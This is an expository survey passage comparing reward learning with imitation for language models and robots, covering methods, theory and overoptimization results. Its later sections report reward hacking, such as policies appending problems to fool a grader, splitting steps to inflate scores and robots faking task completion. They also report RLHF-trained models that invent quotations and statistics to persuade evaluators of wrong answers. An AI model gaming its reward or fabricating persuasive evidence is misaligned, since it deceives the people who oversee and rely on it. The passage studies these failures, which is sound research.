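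Under this weaker assumption, choosing the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable can fail. Suppose the possible answers to every question are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate marking rules. Rule A accepts only 0 and rule B accepts both answers, so 0 is always safe. If rule A is true, every demonstration shows 0, but no number of zeros can rule out B. The learner will answer 0 to the questions in its training data. On a new question it may answer 1, because rule B allows that and doing so doesn't make the demonstrations any less probable.

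A real language model trained only on zeros would very likely answer 0 to new questions too, so this example shows a gap in the guarantee for SFT more than a common failure. Joshi and colleagues show that an obvious repair, considering only policies that choose evenly among the answers a rule accepts, can also fail. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers and a false rule accepts 10, with one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, the false rule fits the data better because its policy gives that answer a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/11, yet that policy is right only 10% of the time.

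Their own method gives every candidate rule a weight of 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the answer whose accepting rules have the highest total weight.
2. After seeing the demonstrated answer, drop every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the answer chosen in step 1.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, but the doubling still limits its mistakes. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, and the total weight never rises above its starting value. Each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, so with 1,024 rules the learner makes at most ten mistakes. A simple majority vote among the surviving rules could make more than 500 mistakes.

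If the demonstrator always gives a best possible answer, the method's error after m demonstrations is at most proportional to log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of candidate rules. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. If the demonstrator falls short of the best reward by Δ on average, the bound gains a term proportional to √(Δ · log|R|/m), which shrinks more slowly as m grows.

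The method looks for answers that do well under many possible rewards, unlike the usual reinforcement learning on a learned reward, which settles on one. It also remains theoretical. A direct implementation has to store a weight for every candidate rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical version could replace SFT for language models.

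## How can a reward learned from the same data beat imitation?

Training on a learned reward can beat training directly on the same data, even though the reward model adds no information about the task beyond what is in that data. The leading explanation is that a rule for judging answers is often simpler than a rule for producing them, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. Experiments on summarizing forum posts support this, but they used preference comparisons. The evidence from demonstrations alone is less clear, and some of the gains there probably have other causes.

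It is puzzling that a reward learned from the same data can beat imitation, because processing data cannot add information about their source, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. A reward model trained on 10,000 human judgments can score a million new answers, but the scores add no new human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual explanation from robotics, recovery from mistakes, doesn't fit text well, because a language model normally can't take back a token.

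### A simple reward can require a complicated policy

Swamy and colleagues trace one answer to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward can be simpler than the behavior it produces. For example, suppose a robot can move in four directions in a maze of 100 cells, one of which is the goal. A policy needs a direction for each of the other 99 cells, so there are 4⁹⁹ possible policies. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, there are only 100 possible rewards, one for each cell that could be the goal.

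In standard learning bounds, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is about 137 for the policies and 4.6 for the rewards, so learning the reward should take about a thirtieth as many examples. A single demonstration that stops at the goal may be enough to identify the reward. With a map of the maze, a planning algorithm can then find the best direction in every cell, including cells that no demonstration visited, where a cloned policy has no training examples.

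The planner combined the demonstration with two pieces of information the demonstration did not contain, a map and the assumption that the robot has a single goal. Leaving ties aside, that assumption rules out all but about 100 of the 4⁹⁹ policies, because only those are the best way to reach some goal.

This argument is harder to apply to language models. The result of adding a token is known, but a language reward model is usually a copy of the policy network with a new final layer, so it can represent functions as complex as the policy can. Counting the possible rewards and policies therefore gives the reward model no advantage.

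### When both routes lead to the same policy

Preference comparisons can train a policy in two ways. Offline training adjusts the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. Online training follows the RLHF route, in which a reward model scores new answers from the policy. Swamy and colleagues proved that both give the same policy under ideal conditions. The argument has three steps:

1. Use the log-probability that a policy gives an answer as the answer's score. Every policy then defines a reward, and the theorem assumes that the reward model can represent exactly these rewards.
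2. Fit the scores to the comparisons. This is the same problem whether the scores come from a policy or a reward model, so it has the same solution.
3. Run reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. In the exact solution, an answer's probability is proportional to exp(score). The score is a log-probability, so this returns the policy that offline training found.

For example, suppose there are only two possible answers and people prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons. Offline training gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25. A reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln 3, or 1.10. Reinforcement learning then makes A three times as likely as B, which gives the same probabilities.

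The result holds for any amount of data but assumes perfect optimization. A similar theorem covers training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, in which case online training matches direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a common offline method that scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since the start of training.

### Same comparisons, different summaries

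To find out whether the two routes also agree in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The main comparison worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on about 117,000 posts with reference summaries (SFT).
2. To get the offline policy, train the SFT model with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries.
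3. For the online policy, start from the same SFT model and train a reward model on the same comparisons.
4. Sample 25 summaries of each post from the SFT model, rank them with the reward model, and pair the best with the worst.
5. Train the SFT model with DPO on these new pairs.

The two policies had the same starting point, optimizer, settings and number of training steps, so only the pairs of summaries differed. This is a mild form of reinforcement learning, because the policy generates all its summaries in one batch and doesn't generate more after it has improved.

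With the language model GPT-4o as judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline policy's, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller shares of the comparisons. A round of online training with no new human judgments also improved the finished offline policy. This improvement also appeared in the training objective, which the researchers computed without GPT-4o, so it was not just an artifact of GPT-4o's judging.

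The 10 to 12 points measure the benefit of using a reward model when both methods have the same preference data. They are not a gain over imitation, because the offline policy had already learned from the comparisons.

### Six possible explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the same comparisons |
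| Offline training doesn't keep the policy close enough to its start | Both methods used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Online training is an easier optimization problem | Nearly tripling the number of online training examples barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still improved the offline policy when the data came from a single model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also better on familiar ones |
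| Judging is easier to learn than producing | The gain nearly vanished where this explanation predicted it would |

The third explanation is that the policy's own answers might make a good policy easier to find without adding information, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku puzzle quicker to solve even if the original numbers already determine the solution. If so, adding more of these answers should have helped more, but the additional examples made almost no difference.

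The test of the fourth explanation had a mixed result. When all the summaries came from the SFT model and GPT-4o judged them, online training from the SFT model did only about as well as offline training. This is unsurprising, since the online training amounted to labeling the same model's summaries again with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. But it shows that the size of the gap between online and offline training also depends on where the comparisons come from.

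For the fifth explanation, the researchers compared three kinds of reward model. One gave a single score to the whole summary, one added up token log-probabilities, and one used the reward implied by DPO. The whole-summary model predicted held-out human comparisons best and the DPO reward did worst. As n grew, their best-of-n performance followed the same order. So reward models that score whole answers generalize better, but this doesn't explain why they learn better from the same data.

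The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the first five explanations. For example, the argument against the first shows that the policy's own answers contain no new human judgments, but those answers could still help a learner with limited computing power.

### The generation-verification gap

The sixth explanation is the generation-verification gap, the extent to which learning to judge whether a solution is good is easier than learning to produce one. This explanation revives Ng and Russell's argument without requiring a smaller reward model. Large networks often learn simple functions from few examples, even though they can represent complicated ones. If a simple rule explains people's preferences, training will tend to find it. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, like the 100 useful policies in the maze, while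 offline training searches all policies.

This also explains why the equivalence theorem can mislead. Computing a reward from its policy only takes logarithms, but finding the best policy for a reward requires reinforcement learning. A score for a finished summary can be simple, but a score for each token has to account for everything that might follow, so it is about as complicated as the policy itself. DPO learns a token-level score, so it does not avoid the difficulty of learning to produce answers.

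Swamy and colleagues first tested whether judging summaries is simple. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Network size is only a rough guide to the complexity of the learned function, but the result is consistent with judging being simple.

They then removed the gap in two ways:

The researchers tested two-word summaries by cutting the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5. A policy that makes only one decision can turn the options' scores directly into probabilities without planning ahead, so producing a summary is no harder than judging one. With these short summaries, a round of online training improved the offline policy's win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

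The researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To judge by this measure, a reward model essentially has to store the reference for each post. A model that had stored the references could also write them out, so judging a summary is as hard as producing one. Online training gave no improvement over the offline policy, although a second pass of offline training helped slightly, which shows that the policy could still improve.

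These tests started from the offline policy, so their results are not directly comparable with the gap of 10 to 12 points, which came from training that started from the SFT model. The right comparison is the online round on ordinary summaries, which consistently improved the offline policy.

The explanation predicted both test results, which supports it, but each result could have another cause. Two-word summaries may be too short for one to be much better than another. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate, because a post doesn't determine which words its reference summary uses. The tests therefore show that a learned reward stops helping when the judge is hard to learn or the answer is very short, but they don't rule out every cause other than the generation-verification gap.

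The steady gap across dataset sizes is weaker evidence. With unlimited comparisons, offline training should learn the best policy everywhere and the gap should close. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the available data fall far short of that point. This is plausible, but it means the steady gap neither confirms nor contradicts the explanation.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

The same benefit may appear with demonstrations, depending on what a judge can learn from them. Zeng and colleagues treat both demonstrations and comparisons as human choices. In a demonstration, the person chooses one answer from everything they could have written. If a simple reward explains both kinds of choice, either kind of data should help a model learn it.

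Unlike a demonstration, a comparison includes a rejected answer. There are far too many possible texts to list as alternatives to a demonstration, so most methods use the policy's own answers, as adversarial imitation does. This can teach the judge to detect poor answers, but it can also teach it to recognize the demonstrator's style, in which case judging may be easy to learn but not useful. The summary experiments make a gain from demonstrations plausible, but only tests without preference data can establish it.

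### Inverse reinforcement learning for text

The most direct of these tests comes from Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who compared SFT with two methods that infer a reward from demonstrations. One was Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation. The other, IQLearn, needs neither a discriminator nor practice. It minimizes this loss on demonstrated tokens:

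−log π(a | s) + λ · [v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ · v(s′)]²

The first part is the SFT loss. The second part is a penalty, where v(s) is the estimated value of the text so far, v(s′) is its value after the next token, and γ is a discount on later values. The penalty is zero when the token's log-probability equals the change in value, so it links each choice to the text that follows. If γ is 1 and the value falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the penalty is zero when the token's probability is 0.61 and 0.16 · λ when it is 0.9. Setting λ to 0 reduces the method to SFT.

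IQLearn needs no extra network to estimate the value. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token, and adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. IQLearn uses that number to store the value.

Wulfmeier and colleagues trained Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models on four datasets. The last column gives the rank correlation between IQLearn's inferred reward and the task's usual measure of quality. These rewards came from a version of IQLearn that also trained on some of the model's own answers.

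| Dataset | Models | IQLearn compared with SFT | Reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, news summaries | T5 | Small gain in word overlap | – |
| GSM8K, math problems | T5 and PaLM 2 | Clear gain in accuracy with T5; also better with PaLM 2 | 0.17 |
| TLDR, forum summaries | PaLM 2 | Better, mainly with little randomness in sampling | 0.41 to 0.65 |
| WMT22, English to German | PaLM 2 | Better, mainly with little randomness in sampling | 0.43 |

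A reward computed the same way for SFT had a correlation between −0.05 and 0.04, so IQLearn's reward contained information about quality that SFT's did not. The correlation on math is probably low because only the final number counts there, while the reward covers every token.

IQLearn's gains in quality were mostly modest, and it made the T5 models' answers noticeably more varied. SFT with a bonus for randomness could not match this combination of quality and variety, and its accuracy fell sharply when the bonus was strong. IQLearn helped more with longer answers and smaller datasets. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, SFT got worse as training continued, while IQLearn did not.

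The generation-verification gap probably doesn't explain much of this gain. IQLearn learns token-level values instead of training a separate model to score whole answers, and Swamy and colleagues argue that such values are about as hard to learn as the policy. In the main tests, IQLearn also didn't train on the model's own answers. Adding them barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, although it made the answers more varied. These results fit better with regularization that uses the order of the tokens. Regularization also explained ValueDice's apparent advantage over cloning in locomotion.

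Adversarial imitation does use a separate model to judge answers, but it was much harder to train. With T5, it had to start from an SFT model and needed extra loss terms. With PaLM 2, the researchers found it very difficult to keep training stable. It was also slower. For the smallest T5 model, an update took 189 milliseconds with SFT, 196 with IQLearn and 451 with adversarial imitation, which needed another 443 milliseconds to sample a batch of answers.

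### Playing against an earlier version

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, found a simpler way to contrast demonstrations with a model's own answers. Their method, SPIN, starts from an SFT model and repeats two steps:

1. The current model answers questions from the SFT dataset.
2. A new version learns to favor the demonstrated answers over the current model's answers.

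Let y be the demonstrated answer and y′ the model's own. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−λ · [log(p(y)/p_old(y)) − log(p(y′)/p_old(y′))]))

where p is the new model's probability, p_old is the old model's, and λ controls how cautiously the model changes. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. With λ = 1, it falls to 0.22 if the new model makes the demonstrated answer twice as likely and its own answer half as likely. The log-ratio of new to old probability acts as the reward, so one network serves as both discriminator and policy.

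In one example, the model was asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. The SFT model gave precise percentages that it had probably invented. After one round of SPIN, it described the transport options without percentages, as the demonstrated answer did. Unlike SFT, SPIN trains on the model's own answers, so it can directly lower the probability of invented figures.

The starting model had 7 billion parameters and had already trained on about 200,000 dialogues written by an OpenAI model. SPIN reused 50,000 of the prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests, rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3. Two more passes of SFT on the full dataset added less than 1 point, so the gain didn't come from simply training longer.

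SPIN, however, is designed to match the demonstrator, not surpass it. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model can reproduce the distribution of demonstrated answers, training settles only when it does. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the first 80% of the time while the model gives it 20% of the time. With λ = 2 and perfect optimization, the model's probability of giving that answer rises from 20% to 50%, 67% and 74% in successive rounds, and approaches 80%. SFT has the same target, so any advantage over SFT must come from getting closer to it.

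Swamy and colleagues proved that one version of SPIN matches SFT on average over the model's random answers. This version replaces the logistic loss with a plain difference of log-probabilities and always samples from the current model. The model's own answers then have no average effect, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If a model gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, lowering the log-probability of A changes A's raw score by −0.2. Lowering the log-probability of B changes A's score by +0.8. Weighted by how often each answer appears, these changes are −0.16 and +0.16, which cancel out.

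The actual SPIN loss gives more weight to pairs of demonstrations and generated answers that the model does not yet separate, and the generated answers come from an earlier version of the model. SPIN's advantage over SFT must come from these differences, since contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers is not enough by itself.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran SPIN from a different SFT model in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, and the leaderboard average rose by only 0.9 points, from 59.5 to 60.4. Chen and colleagues had found that SPIN beat DPO after two rounds, even though DPO used 62,000 additional comparisons, but in the later test DPO scored higher, at 63.2.

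### One method for robots and text

The main contribution of Li and colleagues is a method that learns one reward from demonstrations and preferences together. They tested it on both simulated locomotion and language. It alternates between two steps:

1. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on the current reward.
2. An update to the reward raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's own attempts, and the scores of preferred examples relative to rejected ones.

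Standard RLHF learns from demonstrations and comparisons in separate stages, which can waste data, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 70 of 100 demonstrations give answer A and 30 give answer B, but A wins only 3 of 10 comparisons. RLHF multiplies the odds of 70 to 30 by the odds of 3 to 7, so the 10 comparisons cancel out the 100 demonstrations and A gets a probability of 50%. The joint method pools the counts and gives A a probability of 73/110, or 66%.

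The locomotion tests used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 preferences. RLHF started from a cloned policy and stayed near that policy's level without improving it. The joint method started from a random policy and did better than RLHF on all three tasks, over three training runs each, which implies that it also beat cloning.

RLHF failed partly because of its data. On Hopper, the demonstrations scored about 3,560 on average, but the preferred examples in the comparisons averaged only 3,025. A reward model trained on those comparisons alone had no examples of the best behavior. The joint method also trained on the demonstrations, which showed what a better attempt looks like.

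The table shows results for language models with 7 billion parameters. The two joint methods used the same kinds of data, but direct training adjusted the policy without a separate reward model. SPIN used only demonstrations.

| Test | SFT | SPIN | Joint, direct training | Joint, with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, science questions | 54.7% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 43.0% | 43.7% | 60.0% | 58.4% |
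| Winogrande, resolving pronouns | 77.3% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K | 39.9% | 39.5% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.2% | 83.6% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 59.7% | 58.6% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| Average | 59.5% | 60.4% | 64.3% | 64.8% |

The joint method with a reward model gained 5.3 points over SFT, and almost half of that gain came from TruthfulQA. Direct training gained nearly as much, so the separate reward model added little. Most of the improvement came from the preferences and from how the methods combined the data.

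The reward model made more difference when the policy had to write full responses. Li and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless, using 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, and had an independent reward model score its responses. The joint method with a reward model scored 1.17, direct joint training 0.75, and standard RLHF 0.71. This fits the generation-verification gap, because five of the six leaderboard tests only require a model to choose among given answers, so a better way of learning to write can do little to raise those scores. But the support is weak, because the two experiments also differ in model size, data and scoring.

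Reinforcement learning from a learned reward beat imitation in both locomotion and language, but these results don't show which kind of task gains more, because a robot's return, a leaderboard percentage and a reward model's score have no common scale. Both gains also depend on preferences that the imitation baseline did not have.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also worked across domains, using a grid world and language model fine-tuning. They learned from demonstrations of uneven quality. Each demonstrator comes with a limit on how far they fall short of the best possible performance, and the method keeps only the rewards consistent with every limit.

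Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and only the correct one earns a point. Suppose also that each of two demonstrators averages at most 0.5 points below the best possible score. The first answers A half the time and C half the time, and the second splits evenly between B and C. If A were correct, the second demonstrator would score a full point below the best, which is more than the assumption allows. If B were correct, the same would be true of the first, so the correct answer must be C. A policy trained on the reward inferred from these demonstrations always answers C, while an exact copy of the pooled demonstrations answers C only half the time.

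Choosing the most common answer would also work in this example, but it can fail when the demonstrators share a bad habit. Kim and colleagues prove that their method can recover suitable rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrations together rule out enough wrong rewards. They also construct cases where the error of older methods based on likelihood or rankings stays fixed while the upper bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. They report that their method outperformed the baselines in both domains. But the method is also given limits on the demonstrators' shortcomings, and ordinary demonstrations don't reveal how much better someone could have done.

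## When does training on a learned reward do worse than imitation?

Training on a learned reward does worse than imitation when the policy finds behavior that the reward model scores too highly, or when the reward gives too little guidance to learn from. Both have happened in experiments. Dash and colleagues' self-judging language model did worse than its SFT baseline, and Luo and colleagues' robots did worse than behavior cloning at dashboard assembly when they practiced without human corrections.

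### How the score and the true result come apart

Overoptimization usually develops as follows:

1. The reward model learns from a limited set of answers or attempts, often ones that an earlier policy produced.
2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common. At first most of this behavior really is better, so the score and the true performance rise together.
3. The policy moves toward behavior that the reward model has not seen. The reward model makes larger errors there, and some poor behavior gets a very high score.
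4. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including the overrated behavior. The score keeps rising while true performance levels off and then falls.

Random errors in the scores do not fully explain the fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a case where the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, true quality rises by half as much as the score, so raising the score never makes the policy worse.

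Performance falls only if the reward model relies on a pattern that doesn't hold outside its training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure to cause most of the decline they measured.

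### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, because measuring the decline with people would have taken too many judgments. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels and optimized a language model against each one, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. They then scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

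The researchers set the language model's average gold score after SFT to zero, so the sign of its score after training on the learned reward shows whether that training did better or worse than imitation.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the SFT model. These formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

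Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each n corresponds to a point on the curve. With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
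| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The gold score, measured in standard deviations, peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, so choosing among more than about 147 answers lowers the score. The policy would still score higher than the SFT model until it chose among about 24 million answers. Overoptimization therefore reduces a policy's gain over imitation long before it makes the policy worse than imitation.

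Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimizing against them led to higher peak gold scores. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

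Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did.

The study's averages can hide errors on individual questions, such as the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing among 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked one about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is clearly an imperfect substitute for a person, and the experiment cannot measure mistakes that human raters make.

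### Do larger or generative reward models solve the problem?

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The authors varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that each reward model could reach. At all three sizes, this score rose roughly with the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model.

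Their theory explains why extra comparisons help so slowly. In a simplified model where true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. With σ and p both equal to 1, the limit is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 38%. The KL divergence beyond which more optimization can't raise the limit goes from 7.6 to 14.5.

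These results suggest that larger reward models improve the outcome but do not remove the limit. However, Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy, and a trained policy could have found behavior that never appears in a fixed set of samples.

Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, can also fail badly. In some runs that *ScalePRM* (2025) describes, a policy learned to append another problem to its answer. The reward model graded that problem instead of the real one and gave a perfect score, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

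Other policies exploited a reward for the share of correct steps by splitting correct steps into smaller ones. If one of three steps is wrong, the share is 67%. Splitting each of the two correct steps into ten raises it to 20 out of 21, or 95%, without fixing the mistake. The same study reports that a generative reward could also beat exact answer checks on competition mathematics, so the outcome depends heavily on how engineers turn the verdicts into a reward.

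*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that more reasoning in the judge does not necessarily make it more robust. A larger policy doesn't fully prevent reward hacking either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%, even with clean data and the better of two rewards.

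Removing the separate reward model does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

### Answers that people cannot easily check

Human raters can make the same mistakes as the reward model that learned from them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, first by imitation on 531 examples, then by reinforcement learning on one of two learned rewards. One reward was learned from human judgments of arguments on this kind of task, and the other from general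 preferences between chatbot answers.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Reading its 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace takes about 15 minutes, so they could check only parts of it.

| | Task-specific reward | General reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval of the model's answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
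| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

True accuracy barely rose. After reinforcement learning with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't simply trying less hard.

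Both models invented evidence, but the imitation model's evidence was often irrelevant or contradicted its own answer. The model trained with reinforcement learning argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

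When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for correct answers, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less. This is good evidence that the learned reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. However, the training inputs contained the question and the two options but not the passage, so the model had to rely mostly on general knowledge. This probably made persuasion much easier to learn than accuracy. A model that could read the passage might have improved at both.

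When answers are hard to check, training on a learned reward can raise approval without improving accuracy. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve every right answer and 40% of wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. If better-written arguments raise the approval of wrong answers to 70%, the overall rate rises to 85% with no change in accuracy. To reach 85% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 75% of the time. A reward model trained on these approvals rewards both improvements equally, and better writing is usually easier to learn.

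If raters could quickly catch every wrong answer, better writing would earn no extra reward. Longer time limits and better checking tools should therefore reduce the problem. The three-minute limit cannot be the only cause, though, because the task-specific reward was based on judgments from people who had no time limit.

### Rewards that work for only one policy

In control tasks, a learned reward that works for the policy trained alongside it can fail when used to train a new policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for HalfCheetah from comparisons while training a policy on it. They then froze the reward and trained new policies on it from scratch, and these often did much worse under the true reward.

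When the first policy practiced for 8 million steps instead of 1 million, with the same number of comparisons, it performed better, but new policies trained on its reward performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a good policy produces comparisons mostly between good attempts, so the reward model learns little about how to improve on poor behavior, which is where a new policy starts.

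An engineer who needs only the first policy can keep it and discard the reward. But the result weakens one of the main arguments for learning a reward, that it can be reused with another robot, algorithm or environment.

A learned reward may fail in a new environment even if it was trained on exact labels. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network trained on the true rewards from an expert's play in a simple grid world matched the true reward closely there. In a new environment, an agent following the network's reward would have gone to an object that destroyed the goal, earning a true return of zero.

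Robots can also exploit a false signal of success. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on robots with a video-language model as the only source of reward. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, the usual failure was that the robot raised the predicted progress without completing the task. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly hidden objects, and gave reward when an object was only near its target or aligned with it. A robot could therefore earn reward by holding a peg over a hole without inserting it.

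People make similar mistakes when they judge from video. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

SOLE-R1's own reward model usually detected when a task was unfinished, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

### Correct rewards that give too little guidance

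A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still be hard to learn from. Suppose a robot has to open two doors, and random movement opens each with a probability of 1% per attempt. A reward only for opening both is correct, but the robot would earn it about once in 10,000 attempts, so it would have about a 10% chance of earning any reward in its first 1,000. If the robot also got credit for opening the first door, it would earn that credit about ten times in those 1,000 attempts. Adding such partial credit is called reward shaping.

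In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) found this problem with rewards inferred from demonstrations. A language model writes the reward as a short program and keeps revising it until the program gives higher values to the expert's states than to states from other behavior. On BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, the programs separated the two kinds of state perfectly.

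On a task called OpenTwoDoors, the policy got stuck when it trained on a reward program that was correct but had no shaping, or partial credit for progress. Sapora and colleagues then gave the language model complete expert attempts and asked for a reward that rises steadily along them. The policy learned faster with the new program and solved the task. However, a policy trained on the environment's true reward, which came only at the end, also solved it, so the lack of partial credit may not fully explain why the first program failed.

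On another door task, a policy trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on the true reward, even though the inferred reward separated the recorded states perfectly. The program may have given too little guidance or been wrong about states missing from the recordings. The main tests have no cloning baseline, so they do not show whether imitation would have done better.

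Shaping also gives the policy more sources of reward to exploit. Credit for approaching a hole helps a robot learn to reach it, but can also lead the robot to hover there. Imitation avoids the choice of whether to shape the reward because it trains the policy directly on the demonstrated action at each step.

### How well do the remedies work?

Gao and colleagues found that the widely used KL penalty raised the learned score at a given distance from the SFT model but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

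**Early stopping** can preserve the whole gain if training stops when true performance peaks. In the illustrative curve above, stopping at 147 answers instead of 60,000 avoids a loss of 0.27 standard deviations. The learned score keeps rising past the peak, so engineers have to find it by measuring true performance at intervals, for example with careful human ratings.

The right stopping point may also carry over from one policy to the next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed rewards, then trained new policies on them. The policies were nearly optimal in three simulated environments, but in one, glucose monitoring, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

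Ensembles average the scores of several reward models. If one of five models wrongly gives a state a score of 10 and the others give it 0, the average is only 2. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a small two-room simulation where the agent earned reward for staying in one of the rooms. With a single reward model, many new policies did much worse than the original, and some earned almost no reward. With five, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

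That is a large effect in a very simple task. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles also reduced overoptimization in language models, but in one of those studies, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles do not eliminate it. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as a preference for confident quotations learned from the same raters.

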